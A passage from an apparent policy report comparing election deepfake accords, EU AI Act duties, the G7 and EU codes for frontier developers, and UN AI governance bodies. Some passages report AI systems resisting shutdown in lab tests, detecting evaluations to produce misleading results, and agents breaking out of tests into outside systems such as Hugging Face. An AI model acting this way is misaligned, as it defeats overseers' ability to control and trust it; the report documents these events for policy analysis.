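The commitments expired at the end of 2024, and there is no sign that the companies renewed them. The Munich organisers held a roundtable on the accord's future in February 2025. That month, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve on the AI Elections Accord* (2025) argued for permanent measures, partly because companies' temporary election policies had missed important moments outside the periods they covered. Twenty-four American civil society groups were still asking companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord in June 2026, in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). They complained that several platforms had cut back their election programmes and now relied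 on user-written notes instead of professional fact-checkers.

Companies have since made separate plans for the American midterm elections of November 2026. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared them in June. OpenAI banned the use of its products for mass campaign messaging, refused political advertising and put hidden marks in its generated media. Anthropic, which does not offer an image, audio or video generator, tested how its models responded to requests to help manipulate elections. Google had tools to detect AI-made media and let politicians look for fakes of themselves on YouTube. Microsoft had not updated its earlier plans, and xAI had no clear election policy.

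Some of these measures are more specific than anything in the accord. But separate plans are a poor substitute for cooperation, because a platform can reliably label video made with a rival's AI tools only if it can read the hidden marks those tools add.

On 21 October 2026, Warner told reporters that he had written to 25 large technology companies accusing them of failing to keep their promise to remove or clearly label election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he said (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). If he meant the Munich accord, he overstated its terms. The companies had never promised to remove every fake, and their commitments had expired almost two years earlier. These limits are a weakness of the accord more than a defence of the companies. In a March letter to the companies, Warner (2026) had called voluntary efforts, including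 the accord, "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms.

### EU rules with penalties

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since August 2023, the first companies in this group have had to assess at least once a year how their services could harm elections and public debate, and reduce those risks. The law suggests labelling deepfakes as one way to do this. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

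The law does not make a platform responsible for every false claim about a candidate. If a faked recording spread the night before a vote, the Commission would ask whether the platform had prepared for such fakes and had reasonable ways to respond. This standard gives companies room to protect satire and political speech, but makes violations slow to prove.

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label, and readers must be able to find out who paid, how much they paid and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such advertisements in the three months before a vote. The rules apply whether or not anyone used AI, but they do not cover unpaid posts by ordinary users. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU, citing the difficulty of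 complying.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that make generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, and people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Obvious satire and art need only a discreet notice. These duties became applicable in August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation*), although the Commission had proposed giving existing systems more time to add the marks. The duty to disclose does not apply to purely personal, non-professional use, so a private individual who made a fake video as a hobby might not have to label it, though a campaign agency would.

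The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. A chatbot that a party built to win over undecided voters would probably qualify, but software that only plans a candidate's travel would not, because voters never see its output. General chatbots are harder to classify because the category depends on the developer's intended use, and a campaign could use one to persuade voters even if its developer never intended that. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

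American companies face much less consistent rules at home. By September 2026, federal courts had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii on free speech grounds, according to Mills, and more than 30 different state frameworks remained.

### What AI did in the 2024 elections

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate a candidate's speeches. In the deceptive cases, they judged that similar material could have been made cheaply without AI. They concluded that political misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on new ways of producing it.

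The 78 cases are good evidence that convincing fakes did not appear in the large numbers people expected. They are weaker evidence about total harm, because they came from a list compiled by journalists, who could easily have missed a recording that circulated only in private messaging groups.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024, but it rejected the idea that people had exaggerated the threat. Warner wrote that the Biden robocall and Russian fakes had little meaningful effect on the American elections. *AI and Elections*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, judged that the effects had been far smaller than people feared.

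Romania is the most serious possible exception. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Just Security notes that the court cited the extensive use of AI. But the declassified intelligence files mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and hidden payments to influencers, and the court also objected to undeclared campaign spending. The case shows how much damage online manipulation can do, but it is poor evidence for the danger of deepfakes, because none of these tactics requires faked recordings.

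On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act over its handling of election risks. The Munich accord would have been little help in this case because it covered fake media, not networks of fake supporters.

### How far chatbots can shift voters

Experiments suggest that AI may sway voters more through conversation than through fake video. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

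People can move several points on that scale without changing their vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to have the conversation, whereas a real campaign would have to persuade people to start one. Bernard doubts that ordinary users often work through their voting decisions with a chatbot, though he accepts that it could influence them if they did.

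*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations packed with factual claims were the most persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Verified Voting and its co-signatories state that chatbots are "actively using false statements to persuade voters", citing a news report on chatbot persuasion. That wording overstates the results of these experiments, because researchers had instructed the chatbots to persuade.

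Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Before Scotland's May 2026 election, researchers found that chatbots answered 34% of election questions wrongly, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*. The Munich accord did not cover text, so it applied to neither these mistakes nor deliberate persuasion.

### Whether the danger is growing

Linzer and Harper (2025) warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* that people should not mistake the absence of catastrophe in 2024 for stability. Tim Harper, who works on elections at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Route Fifty that both American parties were abandoning the restraint they had shown in 2024 and that technology companies had little political incentive to step in (*AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025).

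Tests from 2026 support the view that safeguards are weak. The Brennan Center found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves (Ahmed, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). When it retested six image generators in October, only one company showed real improvement (Ahmed and Doyle, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, 2026). In a test that month by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, OpenAI's new image generator produced false images about midterm candidates in 80% of cases (*Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026).

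These tests measured what the tools would make on request before the midterms. They do not show how many voters saw or believed such images. In a case from the same month that is closer to real harm, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them, according to a researcher Ahmed quotes.

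On the available evidence, the fear that a deepfake would decide a major election in 2024 was overstated. There is more reason for concern about later elections, but it is based more on what AI can now do than on any measured change in votes. Even a small effect could matter in a close race, and it would be very hard to detect.

### Scores for the accord and the EU rules

| Measure | When it applies | Largest fine | Score on election interference |
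| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munich accord | 2024 only | None | 2 |
| Digital Services Act | Since August 2023 for the first large platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3 |
| Political advertising regulation | Since 10 October 2025 | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3 |
| AI Act: marking and disclosing AI-made content | Since August 2026; more time proposed for existing systems' marks | €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if higher | 3 |
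| AI Act: systems meant to influence votes | Originally from August 2026; Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 | The same | 3 |

The accord scores 0 on the other seven risks. Its signatories mention cyberattacks on campaigns, but as a separate election problem that they don't connect to AI. The EU laws score 3 because regulators can investigate and impose fines. The first two laws apply to online manipulation whether or not it involves AI, while the AI Act's disclosure rule might not cover a fake that a private individual made for fun.

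## The G7 and EU codes for developers of advanced models

The EU's AI Act requires labels on deepfakes and sets duties for the companies that build the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how those companies can meet these duties. The G7 had agreed on a code for developers almost two years earlier. Developers who follow either code should consider near-term and long-term risks together, but only the EU's code is backed by a regulator.

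### The Hiroshima code

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process at a summit in Japan in May 2023. That October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the resulting code of conduct. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 voluntary actions. Under the first, developers should test their systems at several stages, especially before release, and pay attention "as appropriate" to seven groups of risks:

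- **CBRN:** AI that makes it easier to develop or obtain weapons, including for groups other than states.
- **Cyber:** AI that helps people find and exploit weaknesses in software.
- **Health and safety:** systems that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure.
- **Self-replication:** models that copy themselves or train other models.
- **Harm to individuals and communities:** bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law.
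- **Democratic values and human rights:** this group includes disinformation.
- **Chain reactions:** a single event whose effects spread through a whole city, community or field of activity.

The Hiroshima code names self-replication, which makes it more specific about loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration, which followed within days. But the code does not mention misalignment or models that resist being shut down.

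Other actions set out how developers should respond. They should publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of red-teaming, and use watermarks or similar techniques where feasible. The code encourages them to manage their training data to reduce bias. Developers should also manage environmental and climate impacts, but the code doesn't explain how. *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that the text never mentions gender, although its general provisions on bias could cover harms to women.

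The G7 also declared it unacceptable for developers to build or release systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. But the code sets no threshold for a substantial risk and, unlike the Seoul commitments, has no provision for companies to set their own.

### What companies told the OECD

The G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor use of the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework with 39 questions in seven sections. Organisations describe how they identify and manage risks, who is responsible for them, how they handle incidents and how they tell people that content is AI-generated. The OECD publishes the answers.

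*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The submitting organisations included developers of large models, telecoms operators and three firms with fewer than ten employees. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* later put the first-round total at 25.

According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an analysis of the first 20 reports, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to focus on systemic risks. Many organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools. Several said that preparing a report had helped their technical, legal and executive staff work together.

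Bogen and colleagues found the answers too general to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates. The answers were general partly because many questions only asked whether an organisation did something. A company could truthfully answer that it tests its models for dangerous abilities without revealing what the testers tried or how often they succeeded.

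The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and 13 organisations described company-wide practices while 10 mixed these with details of particular models. Participants told the OECD that they strongly opposed any ranking, because it could penalise honesty. That worry is reasonable in a voluntary scheme, since a company can avoid a bad rank by not taking part. But as Bogen and colleagues point out, a company with better practices than its rivals gets little credit if outsiders cannot see the difference.

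The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, with simpler questions and separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). They included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. *Unmitigated?* (2026) welcomes the new version's questions about AI agents and systemic risks, but warns that a company could report on its risk management without naming any risk it faces.

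### How the AI Act sorts risks

The law firm Kennedys explains that the EU's AI Act sorts most AI by use, banning some uses, setting strict requirements for high-risk systems, and imposing transparency duties on some less risky applications. For example, the Act bans social scoring by governments or companies. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its developer must manage risks such as bias. A customer-service chatbot mostly just has to make clear that it is not human.

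This arrangement does not work well for general-purpose models, because the same model can rank job applicants and write malicious code. The Act therefore adds duties for their developers. All developers must provide documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

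The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. A computer doing a billion billion of these every second would reach the threshold in just under four months. California's frontier AI law sets a threshold ten times higher.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model trained by better methods can be more capable than a larger one. But a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. They wanted the European Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability,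 or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

### The EU code's four main risks

The EU code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and it requires signatories to always assess four risks.

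| Risk | What the code means by it |
| --- | --- |
| CBRN | A model makes attacks or accidents significantly easier to cause, or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | A model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | A model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

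The chapter describes loss of control in unusual detail. It lists as possible causes misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models building other AI systems on their own.

Of the four risks, harmful manipulation is the closest to election interference, and the code mentions damage to democratic processes. The code also covers persuasion over several turns of a conversation, which the Munich accord left out. A developer that signed the code has to test whether its chatbot could shift voters' opinions at scale, even if the chatbot never produces a fake image.

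Signatories must also consider a longer list of risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, threats to economic security and concentration of power, but they only have to carry out the full assessment for those they identify as systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Much simpler software has discriminated against job applicants, so a developer could conclude that bias in hiring is not specific to advanced models and leave it out of the full assessment.

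### From identifying a risk to accepting it

For each risk it identifies, the company follows these steps:

1. It writes scenarios describing how the model could cause the harm.
2. It gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It sets measurable levels of risk, called tiers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. (For risks outside the main four, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.)
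4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards and starts again.

Suppose a company defines its top cyber tier as the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Its model completes every stage of the test except the last. The company has not seen it reach the tier, but a user with better tools might get it through the last stage. The safety margin is meant for cases like this. The company might at first give access only to vetted security firms, then test again.

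The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but it must now justify the decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By the time the model goes on the market, the office should normally have an unredacted report with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of what the model did in each test. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

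Signatories also agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage. They have ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

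### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that do not sign the EU code must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they comply. Signing mainly saves a company from having to design its own method and persuade the AI Office that it is good enough.

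### What the EU can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents and order a company to fix a problem. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for the Act's deepfake rules. Fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, so a signatory that missed one of the code's steps could argue that it had met its legal duty in another way.

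The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It may struggle to do much more because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chapter's drafters had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit.

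The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 exposed another weakness. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI had signed the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. It may have sent a confidential report that Benifei did not know about, or judged that the deadline did not apply. Either way, the Commission had no power to fine OpenAI at the time.

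The EU has still gone further than most governments. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They found none outside the EU that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

### What the 2026 changes postponed

An amendment to the EU AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The National Law Review describes the delay to those rules as the amendment's most significant change.

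| Rules | Original start | Start after the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure and marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
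| High-risk uses, including employment, education, credit and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay to high-risk rules also applies to systems meant to influence voters. Some other changes could help people affected by biased systems. For example, the Omnibus gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

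### Do frontier models now come first?

The EU's duties on frontier models now apply before many of its AI-specific duties on discrimination. In January 2027, a company that released a model above the threshold would have to assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the Commission could fine the company if it didn't. A company selling a program that ranks job applicants would have another 11 months before the Act required it to check for bias.

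The Omnibus created only part of this gap. Under the original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models already started a year before those for most high-risk uses. Both were due to become enforceable in August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed enforcement of the high-risk rules by 16 months.

The EU's earliest rules banned present harms such as social scoring, and the disclosure duties for deepfakes started on schedule, so the claim is wrong if it means that the EU dealt with long-term risks before near-term ones. The law firm Cobalt warned companies not to let the delay to other rules make them overlook the disclosure duties. European equality and data protection laws already apply to the hiring program. A rejected applicant can sue for discrimination but may find it hard to prove without the records that the high-risk rules will require.

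The timing is also little evidence that the EU delayed the rules in order to concentrate on frontier risks. The Omnibus gave businesses more time, and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that an exemption for machinery followed lobbying by Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Many governments were also behind with preparations. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance, which should have been in place the previous August.

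### Objections to the EU code

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing is optional and Meta can show compliance in its own way, which partly answers the complaint, but the AI Office will probably use the code as its benchmark when it judges other methods. Meta's largest American rivals, however, accepted the safety chapter, including xAI, which rejected the other two chapters.

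The AI policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that the EU can enforce its rules on American developers. Schwab and colleagues summarise his view that enforcement is politically fragile and that the United States treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. They also cite an argument that the EU's rules will have less influence abroad than its privacy law did, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe.

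The counterargument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Both sides may be right about different parts of the code. If a company trains its model to refuse requests for help with pathogens, users everywhere get the safer model, but only the AI Office gets the detailed report. The August requests for information are weak evidence against Leicht because requesting information is one of the easiest powers to use. A large fine or a forced withdrawal would be much stronger evidence.

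Digital rights groups objected during the drafting that the code treated fundamental rights as secondary to risks such as loss of control. The usual defence is that a code for the most capable models should concentrate on dangers specific to them, while the high-risk rules deal with discrimination where it happens, in hiring offices and banks. This division of work is sensible, but it depends on the high-risk rules being in force. The Omnibus delays them until December 2027, so the defence is much weaker until then.

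### Scores on the eight risks

| Risk | Hiroshima code | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Election interference and disinformation | 2 | 3 |
| Discrimination and other rights harms | 2 | 2 |
| Job loss and concentrated economic power | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental harm | 1 | 2 |
| Cyber misuse | 2 | 3 |
| CBRN misuse | 2 | 3 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 2 | 3 |
| Military use | 0 | 0 |
| *Who has joined* | *No fixed list; 25 organisations reported in the first round* | *21 companies, plus xAI for the safety chapter* |

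The EU code's scores of 3 depend on the AI Act. The Act's fines count here because the Act itself provides for the code as a way to comply, unlike California's fines in the case of the Seoul commitments. Ignoring the Act would lower each 3 to a 2.

Discrimination and environmental harm get a 2 because signatories must report serious incidents but can largely decide for themselves whether to assess these risks in advance. The Act's rules for high-risk uses would score 3 on discrimination, though most do not apply until December 2027. Concentration of power gets a 1 because it appears only in the list of examples. The Hiroshima code's 2 for loss of control is generous, since self-replication is only one way people could lose control of a model.

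## United Nations resolutions, panel and dialogue

The G7 and EU codes come from small groups of mostly rich countries. Nearly every country belongs to the UN General Assembly, and most of its members are developing countries that use AI built elsewhere. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted three main texts on civilian AI, which focus on spreading the technology's benefits. None of them is legally binding, and none mentions loss of control. The Security Council discussed loss of control in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers.

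### The resolution of March 2024

The United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is mainly about development. Governments resolve to close digital divides and use AI to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education. The preamble also lists dangers, including discrimination, invasion of privacy, damage to information integrity, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". The main part of the resolution proposes a response to several of them.

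| Harm | What the Assembly recommends |
| --- | --- |
| Manipulated information | Labels or watermarks where feasible, and media literacy |
| Discrimination | Standards for training and testing AI, including checks for bias in data |
| Unfair automated decisions | Notice, explanation, and human review or a remedy |
| Damage to workers | Research on labour markets and support for those affected, especially in poorer countries |
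| Weak competition | Policies that help small businesses and keep markets fair |

The Assembly only "encourages" most of these measures. The resolution's strongest clause calls on all states to avoid or stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Each government would decide which systems those are. In ARTICLE 19's joint statement, *UN*, nine civil society groups still welcomed the clause because getting governments to accept such wording had been "an uphill battle". They were less happy that the resolution promised no money for closing digital divides.

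When the United States introduced the resolution, its ambassador warned that deepfakes could undercut the integrity of political debates. The resolution doesn't mention deepfakes or elections, though its advice on labelling would apply to both. It also omits cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It calls for human oversight, but its examples are about reviewing automated decisions, as when an official checks a benefit claim that a program has refused.

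### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* on 22 September 2024 as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The compact covers digital technology in general. Its first objective is to close digital divides, and its fifth and last is to govern AI.

The compact addresses politics more directly than the March resolution does. In it, governments agree to protect the integrity of democratic processes and call on technology companies to identify AI-generated material, for example with labels or watermarks. They also want companies to assess how their products affect human rights. They acknowledge that a few firms and countries hold much of the world's technological capacity and market power, but don't propose a specific remedy.

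On more advanced dangers, the compact has only a general line about the need to "identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology". Governments could cite that line about either runaway AI or faulty welfare software. The compact's most important decision on AI was to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and governments left the details for later.

### Creating the panel and the dialogue

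Those details took almost a year to settle. The UN General Assembly adopted its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For instance, it can report that tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable, but it is not supposed to tell governments to require better ones by law.

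The Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. The resolution lists seven topics for discussion, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and "robust human oversight", but it describes almost no specific harm. A delegate could raise loss of control under the topic of human oversight, but the co-chairs are not required to put it on the agenda.

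Money is also limited. The Assembly asked the UN Secretariat to support both bodies from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions for the rest.

### What the limit to civilian AI removes

All three texts cover only the "non-military domain", which excludes autonomous weapons, software that selects targets and the use of AI in nuclear command. Governments discuss weapons in separate UN talks, so this limit avoids some duplication. It probably also made the texts easier to adopt without a vote.

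Military and civilian AI are hard to separate in practice because armies and civilians can use the same model. Suppose a rescue agency uses an image-recognition system to find survivors after an earthquake, and an air force uses it to find vehicles to bomb. The March 2024 resolution recommends testing the system for the first use but does not address the second, where an error could kill more people. The ARTICLE 19 statement raised a similar objection, arguing that safety standards should apply to military AI at least as much as to civilian AI, that blanket exemptions are inconsistent with international law, and that nobody had defined the difference between military and civilian AI for systems with both uses.

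Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI while drafting the 2025 resolution. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) only recalled that the Global Digital Compact was about non-military matters. The third draft stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" military AI. The fourth draft and the final text extended the exclusion to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. The panel might have argued under the second draft that it was free to study military AI, but the final wording leaves it little room to do so, even if there is strong evidence of danger.

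### The panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. A full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The executive summary starts with harms that are already happening, such as AI-generated images of child abuse, chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, persuasive falsehoods and AI-assisted cyberattacks. It then covers possible future risks, including catastrophic misuse by people with little expertise and systems that humans cannot control. Next, it discusses the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, which the panel thinks could help authoritarian governments and weaken democratic accountability. The panel does not rank these risks,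 and the order seems to reflect the amount of evidence for each.

The panel found no reliable methods for preventing loss of control over highly autonomous systems. It cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and produce misleading results.

Most of the report is still about subjects other than loss of control. Of the eight headings under which it sets out its main evidence, only one is about AI agents, the systems most relevant to that risk. Four are about who builds AI, who can use it and what countries need in order to benefit. The panel reports, for example, that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. The report also covers bias and environmental harm, which the 2026 edition of Bengio's other report largely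 left to bodies like the panel.

The panel usefully connects inequality with safety. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and most governments lack the staff to assess the most capable models. A country that cannot test a model in its own languages has to trust the developer's tests in English. Building testing capacity in poorer countries would therefore help with both the UN's older concern, inequality, and its newer one, safety.

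The panel is less careful about elections. It states that deepfakes of candidates have "heavily influenced" some elections. This claim goes further than the evidence from 2024, when researchers found no direct proof that AI fakes had changed a major result. The report's own case study is more cautious. It counts 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries over a year and notes that experts disagree about whether AI interference explains the best-known cases.

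The panel could not reach confident conclusions about AI's overall effect on jobs. In one set of American data, employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish studies found almost no effect. The panel also could not determine how much AI has increased the danger of chemical and biological attacks by non-state groups, although studies suggest that such attacks now take less expertise.

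UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew a firmer conclusion than the panel can under its mandate. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the launch, according to UN News (2026).

### The Geneva Dialogue

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, co-chaired the dialogue, according to Brookings.

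The meeting produced a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists its recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. Many participants wanted developing countries to be able to build and govern AI as well as use it, which would require investment in computing power, data and skills. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, likewise asked for financing and measurable progress on existing promises in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

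Loss of control is not among the themes CADE lists. Some delegates probably raised it, since they had just received a scientific report that discussed it at length, but it did not become a main subject.

CADE counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, far more governments took part than at Bletchley or Seoul. This matters because 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, according to UN trade and development figures cited by the panel.

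The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could have a more substantial result. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue.

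### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. It was the council's first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

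Four experts and executives briefed the council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their proposals in the most detail.

| Speaker | Main concerns | Proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio, scientific panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control | A shared definition of AI incidents, joint reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
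| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Keeping advanced AI under human control | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and rapid incident reports |
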